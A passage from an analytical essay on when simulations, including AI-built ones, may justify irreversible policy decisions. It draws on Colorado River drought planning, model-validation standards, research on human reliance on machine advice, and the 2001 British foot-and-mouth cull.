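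The study found that the existing rules were likely to miss this target under two conditions: a long-run flow below 15 million acre-feet a year, and an eight-year drought averaging below 13 million. (An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres.) The planners then tested four packages of measures, such as saving water, reusing wastewater and removing salt from seawater. A simulated manager took the next measure on the list whenever the reservoirs or recent flows fell below preset levels. In futures with declining flows, the two packages that best protected Lake Mead cost between $5.5 billion and $7.5 billion a year.

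The study did not choose one package, and the states went on to develop the measures they were least likely to regret. It also found many futures in which none of the packages would be enough.

The following years were drier than the drought in that warning. From 2012 to 2021, the river averaged 11.8 million acre-feet a year, the lowest ten-year average on record (Bureau of Reclamation, *DMDU Overview and Approach*, 2026). The states, tribes and Mexico agreed to save more water, but both big reservoirs fell to record lows in August 2026 (Gardner, *The Colorado River Basin Is Running Out of Water*, 2026). Lake Mead stood at 1,038 feet at the end of September (Trapnell, *Shrinking Lake Powell and Lake Mead Water Levels Spark New Record*, 2026).

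The Bureau of Reclamation (2026) said in a July letter that Lake Mead was about 150 feet higher because of the agreements. Without them, the lake might have been close to 895 feet, the level at which water can no longer flow past the dam. The 150-foot difference is a counterfactual claim, but the agreements clearly provided more time.

The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026) says that the existing rules were "not robust enough" and that earlier planning relied too much on probabilities that failed to convey the real risk. Such a probability is usually the share of simulated flows in which a reservoir falls too low, so it depends heavily on which flows the modellers assume.

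For the new rules, the agency tested each plan in 1,200 futures, combining 400 series of river flows with three starting reservoir levels. An algorithm then looked for the flow that best separated success from failure. One plan was likely to let Lake Powell, the other big reservoir, fall below 3,500 feet if the river averaged less than 11.9 million acre-feet over ten years. The river had recently averaged 11.8 million, so people could see that the plan would probably fail if recent flows continued.

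The Colorado River states could not agree on long-term rules. In August 2026, the federal government adopted a ten-year framework and expects to reset the operating rules about every two years (U.S. Department of the Interior, *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations*, 2026). The framework allows cuts of up to 40% in the supply to Arizona, California and Nevada, but the government warned that even this might not stabilise the reservoirs in an extreme drought (Xinhua, *U.S. proposes final review on Lake Powell, Lake Mead reservoirs*, 2026). Nevada has since sued the federal government (Kosnoff, *Nevada Sues Feds as Lake Mead Hits Historic Lows*, 2026).

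The 2012 study identified the right danger, but it did not commit anyone to spending billions of dollars a year to avoid it. Nobody knows what would have happened to the river without the study, so the case is only weak evidence about whether the method improves decisions. It is better evidence that getting seven states to carry out a robust plan is harder than finding one.

### Adaptive management and preset triggers

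Adaptive management means treating a policy as an experiment. Managers act, monitor the results and change the policy as they learn. In the more ambitious version, they deliberately vary the policy, for example by releasing insects in only some valleys, so they can tell the effect of the insects from the effect of the weather.

Adaptive management has a poor record. In 1997, the ecologist Carl Walters, one of its founders, reviewed 25 planning exercises for rivers and coasts. Only seven had led to large experiments, and he considered only two of those well designed. Managers often thought the experiments too expensive or too risky for rare species, and some researchers and officials saw them as a threat to their programmes. In 2013, Martin Westgate and colleagues searched more than 1,300 articles on adaptive management and found 54 projects that claimed to practise it. Only 13 had published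 both monitoring data and an account of the process.

Even established programmes can lose the freedom to experiment. At Glen Canyon Dam, which holds back Lake Powell, scientists have used artificial floods to rebuild sandbars in the Grand Canyon. With the reservoir at a record low, Walton (2026), in *Federal Water Tap, August 17, 2026*, quoted a speaker who worried that the government would no longer allow these experiments to use the dam's bypass tubes.

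Learning from policy may still be a good idea despite this record, but the ministry should treat a plan as adaptive only once someone has the money to monitor it and the authority to change it.

A preset trigger names a measurement, a level and the action that follows. It is meant to stop officials from putting off a painful change, but many triggers are weaker than they look. If forecasts show Lake Mead falling below 1,000 feet, the new Colorado framework requires only a consultation about further cuts. Officials can also abandon a trigger when the action would be painful, much as Canada suspended its target rate of fishing for northern cod to spare the industry. Conservation groups argued in a comment published by Audubon (2026) that the choice on the Colorado was between managing risk deliberately and facing more and more emergency interventions.

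A trigger also has to work early enough for the response to succeed. If a problem grows by a factor of g each year, the response takes d years to organise, and it can handle a problem no larger than M, the trigger should be no higher than

M / gᵈ

Suppose the area that the insects occupy on the island quadruples every year, the ministry needs two years to organise an eradication, and eradication works on up to 100 hectares. The trigger must then be about 6 hectares. With a trigger of 50 hectares, the insects would occupy 800 hectares by the time the teams arrived. After a release across the whole basin, the ministry could not remove the insects whatever trigger it had set, so it needs its triggers during the trial.

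### What makes a trial informative

A trial is useful only if the rival models predict different results for it. The island should therefore have the native plants that are most at risk, similar winters and a comparable mix of weed and other vegetation. The ministry also needs similar plots without the insect for comparison. If the insect would damage native plants on one plot in ten, a trial with only five independent plots has a 59% chance of showing no damage.

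Slow effects are the most likely to go unnoticed. In the earlier example, the share of native plants in the insect's diet was N / (N + 50W), where N was the amount of native plants and W the amount of weed. The table applies this formula to an island where the weed starts at ten times the amount of native plants and halves every year.

| Years after release | Weed for each unit of native plants | Native plants in the insect's diet under model C |
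|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 1.25 | 1.6% |
| 5 | 0.31 | 6% |
| 8 | 0.04 | 34% |
| 10 | 0.01 | 67% |

A three-year trial would look reassuring under all three models. The ministry could wait ten years, but the weed would keep spreading in the basin and the trial would cost far more than 10. Clearing nearly all the weed from some plots by hand at the start would be better, because it would create the dangerous conditions in the first year.

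The ministry should also agree beforehand when the trial ends and what counts as a pass. Suppose the insect is harming native plants, but each yearly survey has an independent 20% chance of missing the damage. If officials agree to judge the insect by the fifth survey alone, they have a 20% chance of wrongly approving it. If they approve it as soon as any of the five surveys finds no damage, the chance is 67%. They should also agree beforehand how much damage would end the trial early, and that an inconclusive result doesn't count as a pass.

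### When a small first step will not work

Some actions work only above a certain scale, so a small trial should usually cover a smaller area at full strength. If each person with a disease would infect four others, a vaccine that fully prevents infection has to reach 75% of people to stop an epidemic from growing. A trial that vaccinated 20% of people across a country would leave each case infecting about three others, and the programme would look like a failure. Vaccinating 75% of one isolated town would be a much fairer test. Similarly, the ministry should offer its fencing payments to every farmer in one valley rather than to a tenth of the farmers everywhere.

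When people disagree about how large an action should be, the smaller option needs its own evidence. Louisiana planned to divert part of the Mississippi River so that its sediment would build more than 20 square miles of land over 50 years, Newsday reported. The state had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the project. It ended the project in July 2025, after a federal agency had suspended a permit and opponents had gone to court, according to NOAA's *Louisiana Moves to Terminate Mid-Barataria Sediment Diversion Project* (2025). A former head of the state's coastal restoration agency called the decision "boneheaded". The state's Coastal Protection and Restoration Authority turned to a medium-sized diversion, which it said would bring similar benefits. The state should have to support that claim with a forecast of the land the smaller diversion would build, because less river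 water normally carries less sediment.

Other actions have no smaller version. A country can't adopt a new currency in one town, for example. Officials can test the parts separately, but they still have to meet the threshold for acting without a trial, which is 0.80 for the insect.

A trial can also be irreversible. In 1995, Australian scientists were testing a rabbit-killing virus in pens on Wardang Island, off South Australia, when it escaped to the mainland, probably carried by insects. Australia wanted fewer rabbits, and many farmers welcomed the escape, but the government had not yet decided to release the virus.

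The ministry can include this risk in its regret table. If a harmful insect had a 5% chance of escaping from the island, the trial's score under model C would fall from −10 to −30, but the trial would still have the smallest maximum regret. If the chance were above 22.5%, not releasing the insect would be the better choice under that rule. The ministry could lower the risk by starting with sterile insects, or with insects of only one sex. It could learn from them what the insect eats when the weed is scarce, but not what a breeding population does over many years.

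In an emergency, the action may no longer work by the time a trial ends. Suppose the weed might spread past a dam during the trial, after which the insect could no longer control it. If the probability p that the release would go well is 0.9, the trial is still better than immediate release as long as the chance of that spread is below one third. Above that, the ministry should release the insect at once. At p = 0.7, the expected loss from releasing the insect without a trial is larger than the expected gain, so the ministry should not do it, however urgent the problem is.

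Before accepting that it must act now or never, the ministry should look for a holding action that keeps the choice open, such as spraying the weed heavily around the dam for two years. The federal government took a holding action on the Colorado River in spring 2026. To keep Lake Powell high enough for its dam to work reliably, the government decided to send an extra 660,000 to 1 million acre-feet of water down from a reservoir upstream, and it cut releases from Lake Powell by 1.5 million acre-feet. It can't repeat such measures indefinitely, because they drain the upstream reservoir and leave less water for users below the dam. A holding action should therefore have a deadline for the trial's results and enough money or water to last until then.

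## Writing the standard down and arranging independent review

A holding action gives the ministry time to gather evidence, but as the deadline approaches, officials may be tempted to accept whatever evidence they have. They can guard against this by writing down in advance what the simulation must show and who will check it. Engineers, drug regulators and government analysts already have rules that require more evidence when a mistake would do more harm.

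### How engineers and drug regulators set the standard

Makers of medical devices use computer models to answer questions such as whether a pump will damage blood cells. Companies used to follow their own practices. Morrison, Hariharan and colleagues explain that people, particularly regulators, were slower to accept the models because they disagreed about how much validation was enough. In 2018, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published a standard, V&V 40, to address this. V&V stands for verification (checking that the software solves its equations correctly) and validation.

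Under V&V 40, a company first defines the model's context of use, which is the model's exact role in a decision. The risk then depends on the model's influence (how heavily the decision relies on it compared with other evidence) and on the consequence of an error. ASME's *V&V for Computational Modeling for Medical Devices*, a set of slides from the committee that developed the standard, shows how the evidence can become more rigorous as the risk rises. At the lowest grade, modellers compare the model's output with an experiment by eye. At the highest, they measure the differences and allow for uncertainty in both the model and the experiment. The company proposes and justifies a grade for each kind of evidence, and a regulator can reject the case.

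If the modellers cannot reach the required grade, they can use the model for a less demanding purpose. The ministry, for example, might use the simulation to choose the site of the island trial rather than to justify the release.

Szabó, an engineer whose company sells simulation software, objects that standards like this one certify a process, so a team can complete every required activity and still not know whether its predictions are reliable enough for the decision. That criticism is fair, which is why the ministry also needs a record of correct predictions.

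V&V 40 also works best where people can test the real thing. ASME's *VVUQ 40.1* (2026) applies it to a metal part of an artificial knee, using a model to identify which size engineers should fatigue-test. Engineers can load that part until it breaks, but the ministry has no second river basin to test on.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) borrowed the idea for its draft guidance for drug companies, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). A company defines the question, the context of use and the risk, then writes a plan for testing the model. It carries out the plan, records any departures, and determines whether the model is adequate for its job. The FDA encourages companies to discuss the plan with it early, and the agency makes the final decision on the drug.

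The draft includes two hypothetical examples. In the first, an AI model alone decides which trial participants may go home after a dose of a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. The model has high influence and an error would have serious consequences, so the risk is high. In the second, an AI system checks from images whether vials contain the right volume of a drug. An error would again be serious, but staff also measure a sample from every batch, so the model has little influence and the risk is medium.

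This guidance was still a draft in mid-2026, more than a year after the comment period closed, according to Henderson, in *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development*. The FDA's commissioner and chief AI officer have left, and Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports uncertainty about how fast the agency's AI plans will now move, although the acting commissioner calls AI a top priority. The agency does have relevant experience. Its *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* counts more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023.

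### How much the simulation has to add

An official could avoid testing the simulation by understating its influence, calling it "one input among many" even if the other inputs are weak. The ministry can prevent this by working out how much support the recommendation needs from the simulation beyond what the other inputs provide.

Let q be the probability that the release would go well, judged on all the other evidence, and let T be the threshold for acting. For p to reach T, a favourable result from the simulation must multiply the odds of success by at least

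K = [T / (1 − T)] / [q / (1 − q)]

A favourable result multiplies the odds that the insect is safe by the chance that the simulation passes a safe insect, divided by the chance that it passes a harmful one. To multiply the odds by at least K, a simulation that passes 95% of safe insects must pass no more than 0.95/K of harmful ones.

| Probability on other evidence (q) | Harmful insects it may pass, threshold 0.80 | Harmful insects it may pass, threshold 0.975 |
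|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 24% | 2.4% |
| 0.75 | 71% | 7.3% |
| 0.90 | Simulation not needed | 22% |

If feeding tests and past releases already put q at 0.75, even a poor simulation could raise the probability to 0.80, because the increase is small. Raising it from 0.75 to 0.975 would require a very good simulation. The calculation works only if the other evidence is independent of the simulation. If the modellers calibrated the simulation to the feeding tests, the calculation would count those tests twice.

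### How British analysts and climate scientists judge evidence

*The AQuA Book* (Government Analysis Function, 2025), Britain's guidance, covers government analysis of every kind. Its first edition followed a review of government models that began after modelling errors ruined a 2012 competition to run trains on the West Coast Main Line. The current edition defines four roles. A commissioner requests the analysis and accepts it as fit for purpose, an analyst carries it out, an assurer checks it, and an approver confirms that the checks were adequate. The analyst and the assurer must be different people.

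The checks should be in proportion to the risk. Officials should do more if the method is new, the decision depends heavily on one analysis or the public will feel the effects. They should assess AI models whose workings nobody can see in the same way. "High risk should not be tolerated", according to the guidance, but officials may depart from this rule if they explain why. If they cannot reduce the risk, they should consider avoiding it or transferring it to someone else. A commissioner who still accepts the risk should fully understand it.

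This guidance would be a good basis for the ministry's rules, but it has gaps. It lists ten factors for deciding how much checking to do, and reversibility is not among them. It treats the harm from an error as mostly outside the analyst's control and concentrates on making errors less likely, but a ministry can also reduce the harm by acting in stages. The person who wants the release may also be the one who accepts the analysis. Checks can also fail, as they did when the Department for Education miscalculated school funding for 2024–25. The department then published an independent review of the mistake.

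The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses research for governments, rates likelihood and confidence separately. Its likelihood scale describes how probable an outcome is, with "likely" meaning at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. Its confidence scale, from very low to very high, describes how good the evidence is and how consistent it is. Teams of authors make both judgements, and outside experts and governments review their drafts. If one untested simulation gave the insect a 90% chance of being safe, the ministry should have low confidence in that figure.

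The IPCC sometimes trusts models less than the spread of their results would suggest. For its 2013 report, it calculated a range covering 90% of the main models' projections of temperature late this century, but judged only that the real temperature was "likely" to fall in that range for a given path of emissions. This allowed for uncertainties that the models did not capture. The ministry should make a similar allowance for its own simulation.

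| Standard | What someone must show | Who decides | Does it cover untried, irreversible policies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASME V&V 40 | Evidence that matches the model's influence and the harm from an error | The company, then any regulator that reviews the case | No, it deals with medical devices |
| FDA draft | The same, through a written plan | The FDA | No, it deals with drugs |
| Aqua Book | Independent checks in proportion to the risk | The commissioner and the approver | It covers the analysis but does not list reversibility as a factor |
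| IPCC scales | How probable an outcome is and how good the evidence is | Teams of authors | They can describe the evidence but set no threshold for acting |

New Zealand's 1996 law on new organisms deals with irreversibility more directly. It requires an independent regulator to refuse a new species that is likely to displace a native one significantly in its natural habitat. The regulator must also consider how easily people could eradicate the species if it became established where it was unwanted. The law contains no guidance on how to judge a simulation.

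### Auditing the question as well as the numbers

A model can meet technical standards and still be built to answer the wrong question, such as how to clear the most weed. Sensitivity auditing, which Andrea Saltelli and colleagues set out in 2013, is meant to catch this. In an ordinary sensitivity analysis, modellers change the inputs to see how much the output changes. Auditors also ask who paid for the model, who framed the question, and who would reject its assumptions. Saltelli and colleagues worry that experts can use mathematics to confuse people, and their paper's title alludes to an Italian novel in which a priest uses Latin to confuse a young man.

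The method has seven rules. Auditors check whether people use the model to impress rather than inform, search for unstated assumptions, and look for uncertainty that someone has understated or exaggerated to suit a purpose. Modellers should find their most fragile assumptions before critics do, and open their work to outsiders. They should also check that they are solving the right problem, and test the model by changing many inputs together.

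The last rule matters because many modellers change one input at a time. If the possible values of three inputs form a cube with the best estimates at its centre, this method never takes the modellers outside the largest sphere that fits inside, which fills 52% of the cube. With ten inputs, the equivalent shape fills only 0.25% of the space, as Saltelli and Paola Annoni pointed out in 2010. The modellers might never test a mild winter in which the weed is scarce and farmers have stopped spraying. An AI system can easily run thousands of such combinations, so the ministry has little excuse for leaving them out.

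If an AI system wrote the simulation, some assumptions may have no human author. Auditors then need the system's complete record of changes, because an explanation the system writes afterwards may not describe how it made a choice.

Sensitivity auditing has no pass mark, and a determined critic can find questionable assumptions in any model. The ministry should therefore ask auditors which of their objections would change the recommendation and what evidence would settle each one.

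### Participation, traceability and disclosure

In *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) propose three conditions for simulations in which language models are used to simulate whole populations. They worry about misuse as well as error. A government could use an accurate simulation of immigrants to improve services for them, or to find the most effective way to drive them out.

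The first condition Luo and colleagues set concerns simulations of marginalised groups. Historical data about such a group may reflect past discrimination, so a simulation that matches the data can make that discrimination look like a neutral finding. Once the finding is in the official record, later modellers may calibrate their own work to it. Luo and colleagues would therefore give these simulations a significant role only if the modellers had worked with the communities on the calibration data, checked the results against people's own accounts, and disclosed what the simulation could not represent.

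The second condition is that people take part in simulations of themselves. As well as commenting on finished results, they should help choose the scenarios, the outcomes and the assumptions about behaviour, and have a formal chance to dispute the interpretation. This can also improve accuracy, as it did when the university officials noticed that aisles and volunteers were missing from their evacuation simulation. In the river basin, the farmers and the fishing villages downstream should both take part, because the villages could lose from a release that benefits the farmers.

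Luo and colleagues go further and treat any conflict between the simulation and a community's reports as a failure of the model. This seems too strong, because farmers may misjudge how much they spray or have reasons to misreport it. A better rule would require an investigation and a published answer for every such conflict.

The third condition is accountability. The official record should show who commissioned the simulation, who chose the scenarios and who validated it. Whoever commissions the simulation should not control its validation, and people affected by the policy need a formal way to challenge the simulation's use. Luo and colleagues point out that American anti-discrimination law depends on tracing a decision to somebody, which nobody can do if the important choices are hidden inside a simulation.

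They also want developers to publish and update a report on each simulation. The report would explain who built the simulation, whom they consulted, why the validation was sufficient, who should interpret the results, and where the simulation has succeeded or failed in use. The 2026 position paper that questioned whether accurate predictions reveal causes adds a six-item disclosure checklist. A good final score can hide problems in how simulated people reach their decisions, and the checklist is meant to expose those problems.

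Neither proposal comes with evidence that disclosure leads to better decisions, and a team can fill in a form without learning anything. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, suggest asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. Their example is a test with 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A high score shows that an AI system can answer such questions, but not that it can reason like a scientist in general. If the ministry's modellers claim that the insect is safe but tested only whether the simulation matched the weed maps, anyone asking these questions would immediately see that the test doesn't support the claim.

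### How people use machine advice

Officials may follow a simulation's bad advice or ignore its good advice, and there is evidence of both. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. A 2012 review by Kate Goddard and colleagues found that wrong advice from clinical software made an incorrect decision 26% more likely than having no software.

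People also seem to rely more on advice when they think it comes from an algorithm. In a 2019 study by Jennifer Logg and colleagues, participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice and could then revise their guess. They moved 45% of the way towards the advice if they thought it came from an algorithm, but only 30% if they thought it came from other people.

Excessive distrust can be just as harmful. Logg and colleagues found that national security professionals gave an algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, and that this made their forecasts less accurate. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues showed in 2015 that people often abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is still more accurate than they are. In a 2024 trial led by Ethan Goh, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76% and those who could not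 scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

Just adding a person to check the machine is therefore not a reliable safeguard. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Ben Green reviewed 41 policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people were mostly unable to provide the oversight expected of them.

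Explanations may not help either. In *Beyond Explainability*, Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) cite research in which explanations increased people's trust in wrong recommendations. They argue that regulators should put more weight on validation by independent bodies, while still requiring explanations where the cost is reasonable. That priority suits the ministry, because an AI system can easily write a fluent account of why the insect is safe.

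Most of this evidence comes from quick, repeated tasks in which researchers knew the right answer. Officials who approve an irreversible action may never make a similar decision again, so they get no feedback on how far to trust the simulation. A quick precaution is to have them write down their own estimate and reasons before they see the simulation's result. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that measures like this, which make people think before accepting advice, reduced overreliance on AI more than explanations did, although participants liked them less.

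### Cost, delay and double standards

Independent review costs money, and reviewers can block good policies. Suppose p is 0.85 and the ministry can't run a trial, so without a review it would release the insect. A review would catch a third of harmful releases but also block 5% of safe ones. If a bad release means a loss of 400, catching harmful releases is worth 20 points on average, and blocking safe ones loses about 4. The review is worth running if it costs less than about 16 points. If the ministry could remove the insect later, so that a bad release meant a loss of only 50, catching harmful releases would be worth 2.5 points, less than the review would lose by blocking safe ones. This is a strong argument against applying the strictest standard to every simulation.

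Review also takes time, but a ministry can reduce the delay by appointing reviewers before it needs them. Britain's tax authority has a small permanent team that reviews analysis from across the department. When time is short, the Aqua Book advises analysts to check the areas of greatest risk first and to state what they did not check. That is often good enough for a reversible measure, but if the measure is irreversible, the ministry should lower its estimate of p to account for the unchecked parts.

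The most serious objection is that a minister's hunch usually faces no test, so if governments demand far more from simulations than from unaided judgement, they may rely on the worse guide. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate, on average, than expert judgement.

The action should have to meet the same threshold whatever the source of the evidence. A ministry that wants to release the insect on the advice of a respected entomologist also needs p to be above 0.80, and should ask the entomologist for a probability, the reasons for it and a record of past predictions. But the formulas in Grove's studies made predictions in areas where people had seen many outcomes, which is rarely true of an untried policy. An AI simulation also needs some checks that an entomologist's advice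 does not, because the simulation was used to search a million policies for the one that looked best.

### A graded scale

The following scale is a synthesis of these standards and the earlier technical checks. No official body has adopted it.

| | To prompt inquiry | To support a reversible measure | To carry weight in an irreversible action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | A list of the main assumptions and known omissions | At least one rival model with different causes | No credible rival that reverses the advice |
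| Predictions | None required | Success on hidden cases that resemble the new one | Success, recorded in advance, on comparable actions or on each link in the causal chain |
| Simulated people | May suggest ideas | Estimates corrected with data from real people | Never the main evidence; a trial measures real behaviour |
| Choice of policy | The number of policies scored | A score corrected for the search | The same advice under other reasonable objectives and small changes |
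| Other safeguards | A person checks each idea | Monitoring, and money set aside to reverse the measure | A smaller step completed, or evidence that none would work |
| Reviewer | A colleague who did not build it | An independent assurer within the government | A panel that the commissioning ministry neither chooses nor controls |

A simulation has to pass every test in a column, so a high score for predictions can't make up for a missing equation.

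The ministry's simulation does not yet qualify for the last column, because model C still predicts damage to native plants. It can prompt inquiry, such as the cage test with very little weed. The fencing payments belong in the middle column, since the ministry can stop paying if the scheme fails.

If the simulation fails a test, officials should ignore its reassuring results and judge the release on the other evidence. They can still go ahead if that evidence alone puts the probability above the threshold. Failing a test doesn't show that the release is dangerous, unless the test has revealed a specific danger.

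Officials also need to classify each decision correctly. A ministry could build release stations, promise farmers a release date and sign a contract to breed the insects. It can reverse each of these steps, but together they may make it very hard to refuse the release. The strictest tests should therefore come before the first step that would make stopping politically or financially difficult.

### Who may stop the decision and what to publish

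Ministers set the threshold, but the review panel should judge whether the evidence meets it. If the panel finds that it doesn't, the release should stop without anyone having to persuade the minister who commissioned it.

Whether ministers may overrule the panel is a harder question. New Zealand's regulator can refuse a new organism, and the FDA can refuse a drug. A veto like that seems right for recurring decisions with an established regulator, but a temporary panel has less claim to the final word on a unique decision. Britain has a useful compromise for public spending. If the senior official responsible for a department's money believes a proposal is poor value or unworkable, they must ask the minister for a written direction before going ahead, and the government normally publishes that direction. A minister who overruled the panel could face the same requirement.

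The field manager should have the power to stop a trial as soon as damage reaches the agreed level, without waiting for permission.

The ministry should publish its evidence early enough for people to challenge it before the release. The record should include the exact claim, the code and data, the model version, the names of those who commissioned, built and checked the model, and logs of assumptions and decisions that mark which ones an AI system made. The ministry should also disclose how many policies the system scored, what objective it used, and which rival models the modellers rejected and why, so that outsiders can judge how the policy was selected. It should publish the dated predictions, including those that failed, the values it assigned to the gain, the loss and the harm from delay, and the panel's full report with any dissent.

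Some material has to stay secret, such as the location of a rare plant or the details of a military plan. Reviewers still need to see everything, and the ministry should state publicly what kind of material it has withheld. A company that refuses to let the panel examine its model should not be able to offer that model as evidence for an irreversible action.

If the release goes ahead, the ministry should publish the later plant counts beside the simulation's predictions, whether or not the two match. The next ministry that considers releasing an insect can then test its own simulation against one more comparable case.

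## The checks applied to the British livestock cull of 2001

In March 2001, with an epidemic growing, the British government had only days to decide whether to kill healthy animals on thousands of farms, and it relied heavily on computer simulations. Researchers still disagree about whether the decision was right. The case long predates modern AI, but it is a useful test of the checks in earlier sections because officials could not wait years for better evidence.

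### Five weeks from the first case to the cull

Foot-and-mouth is a highly infectious viral disease of cattle, sheep and pigs. On 19 February 2001, a vet suspected it in pigs at an abattoir in Essex, and a laboratory confirmed it the next day. By then at least 57 farms had the virus, according to *The 2001 Outbreak of Foot and Mouth Disease* (2002), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. Sheep often show few signs of the disease, and infected sheep had carried it across the country through livestock markets. The government banned the movement of livestock nationwide on 23 February.

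The traditional response was to kill all susceptible animals on infected farms and on farms with a known link to them. But there were too few vets, and in the first five weeks the slaughter took more than 48 hours to finish on over half of the infected farms. On 12 March, the Ministry of Agriculture's own modellers warned that about two-thirds of infected farms might be undetected at any time. The next day, the ministry sent its data to researchers at Imperial College London, Cambridge and Edinburgh.

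On 21 March, epidemiologists told officials that, in the worst case, new cases could reach about 1,000 a day by mid-May if nothing changed. They proposed rapid slaughter on infected farms and on all farms within 1.5 kilometres, which they expected to reduce the epidemic by two-thirds. Two days later, the government's chief scientific adviser, David King, put a similar policy to a meeting chaired by the prime minister. Vets would kill the animals on an infected farm within 24 hours of the farmer's report, and those on neighbouring farms within 48 hours of the disease being confirmed. The government agreed, and the targets took effect on 27 March. A separate cull of sheep within three kilometres of infected farms had already begun in parts of Cumbria and south-west Scotland.

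On 26 April, the government partly relaxed the policy. Vets could now spare healthy cattle on neighbouring farms that took good precautions against infection, and the government exempted some rare breeds. *Modeling disease spread* (Kahn, 2009) links the change to a public outcry over a calf found alive under a pile of carcasses in Devon. The National Audit Office notes that more vets were available by then to monitor the spared animals. The last case came on 30 September.

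### Three models that gave similar advice

The Imperial College team used equations for the average course of the epidemic. The Scientist's *Mathematical predictions for foot and mouth disease* explains that these allowed for different patterns of contact between farms before and after the movement ban. Researchers at Cambridge and Edinburgh simulated each farm separately. In their model, infection depended partly on chance, and the risk varied with the distance between farms and the number of cattle and sheep on each. The ministry's team used an existing simulator called InterSpread, which also followed individual farms but represented several routes of infection.

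The teams' estimates differed, but their advice was much the same. The ministry's team thought that slaughtering animals faster and culling neighbouring farms might halve an epidemic that could otherwise reach 4,000 cases. All three teams' analyses suggested that a farm within 1.5 kilometres of an infected one had a 17% chance of becoming infected later.

On the 17% figure, about 83 of every 100 such farms culled would have stayed healthy anyway. To reduce the total number of farms losing animals, the cull therefore had to save more than 83 other farms, or about five for each of the 17 infections it prevented. Nobody could directly observe how many farms it saved, so the case for the policy depended on the models' estimates of how far the disease would spread from each infected farm.

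### How many farms and animals the cull affected

Vets confirmed foot-and-mouth disease on 2,026 farms and other premises. They also culled the animals on 250 farms with suspected cases and on about 8,570 more as a precaution, according to *The role of pre-emptive culling in the control of foot-and-mouth disease* (Tildesley, Bessell and colleagues, 2009). About 5,300 of the precautionary culls were on farms that officials considered at risk, and the rest were part of the three-kilometre cull and other local culls. The at-risk farms included neighbours of infected farms and farms linked to them in other ways. Officials did not reliably record which were which, so nobody knows exactly how many farms lost animals because of the disputed policy of culling on neighbouring farms.

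Published totals of animals killed range from about four million to ten million, partly because they count different groups of animals. The National Audit Office reports that more than four million were killed to control the disease. Over two million more were killed for welfare reasons, mostly because the movement ban prevented farmers from moving or selling them. These figures exclude many newborn lambs and calves, which the ministry did not count separately from their mothers. *Use and abuse of mathematical models* (Kitching, Thrusfield and Taylor, 2006) gives the highest estimate, about ten million, which probably includes all these groups.

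Some writers also attribute too many of the deaths to the policy of culling animals on neighbouring farms. Kahn links it to nearly six million deaths, but that figure includes animals killed on infected farms or for welfare reasons. The National Audit Office puts the number killed on neighbouring farms at 1.2 million.

### The case against the cull

Kitching and colleagues describe the policy as "driven by unvalidated predictive models" and call the episode a warning about scientific opportunism. In *Destructive tension*, Mansley, Donaldson and colleagues (2011) object that the models relied on data from dissimilar epidemics, inaccurate livestock numbers and highly improbable assumptions about how much virus infected herds gave off and when. The two papers share an author, Thrusfield, so they are not fully independent.

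The critics' most important argument is that the neighbour cull began too late to have caused the turning point. Mansley and colleagues argue that traditional slaughter and the movement ban had brought the spread under control seven days before the cull began. A review by Haydon and colleagues similarly found that new infections peaked between 19 and 21 March.

King replied that the cull itself distorted the record. Vets usually estimated the date of infection after animals showed signs, so a farm culled before its animals showed signs was never counted. Suppose 40 farms catch the virus every day and their animals show signs a week later. If a cull starts on 27 March and removes half of the infected farms before the signs appear, the records will show 40 infections for 19 March but only 20 for 25 March. Infections will seem to have fallen before the cull began, even though 40 farms were still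 catching the virus every day.

The cull did hide some infections from the records, but the number depends on how many of the culled farms had the virus. Tildesley and colleagues cite research suggesting that the proportion may have been as low as a few per cent. In April, vets in many areas culled about five farms as a precaution for each infected one. If 3% of those farms had the virus, the cull hid about 15 infections for every 100 in the records. That could explain a slight fall before 27 March, but not a steep one.

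The critics are probably right that the spread was slowing before the cull began, but the cull may still have shortened the epidemic or made it smaller. A draft report by a European Parliament committee called it "doubtful" that the policy had curbed the epidemic, according to The Independent's *Cull of 6.5m animals 'may not have affected' spread of foot-and-mouth*.

### The case for the cull

Tildesley and colleagues simulated the 2001 epidemic under different policies and counted every farm that lost animals, whether through infection or as a precaution. The ranges in brackets contain 95% of the simulated results.

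| Simulated policy | Farms losing animals | Average length in days |
|---|---|---|
| No culling of neighbours | 13,145 (9,499–16,188) | 346 |
| No culling of neighbours, but other culls on time | 11,894 (8,758–14,590) | 314 |
| Some neighbours culled, chosen from those at lowest risk | 11,405 (9,105–13,186) | 234 |
| Some neighbours culled, chosen at random | 10,413 (8,504–11,796) | 208 |
| All neighbours culled | 9,223 (7,525–11,040) | 195 |
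| All farms within 0.8 km culled instead | 11,125 (8,620–13,845) | 137 |

The real cull fell between choosing neighbouring farms at random and choosing those at lowest risk, because vets culled too many small sheep farms and too few cattle farms. On these figures, it saved about 1,700 to 2,700 farms. Much of the benefit came from leaving fewer animals nearby for the virus to infect, so the cull could help even if few of the culled farms had the virus.

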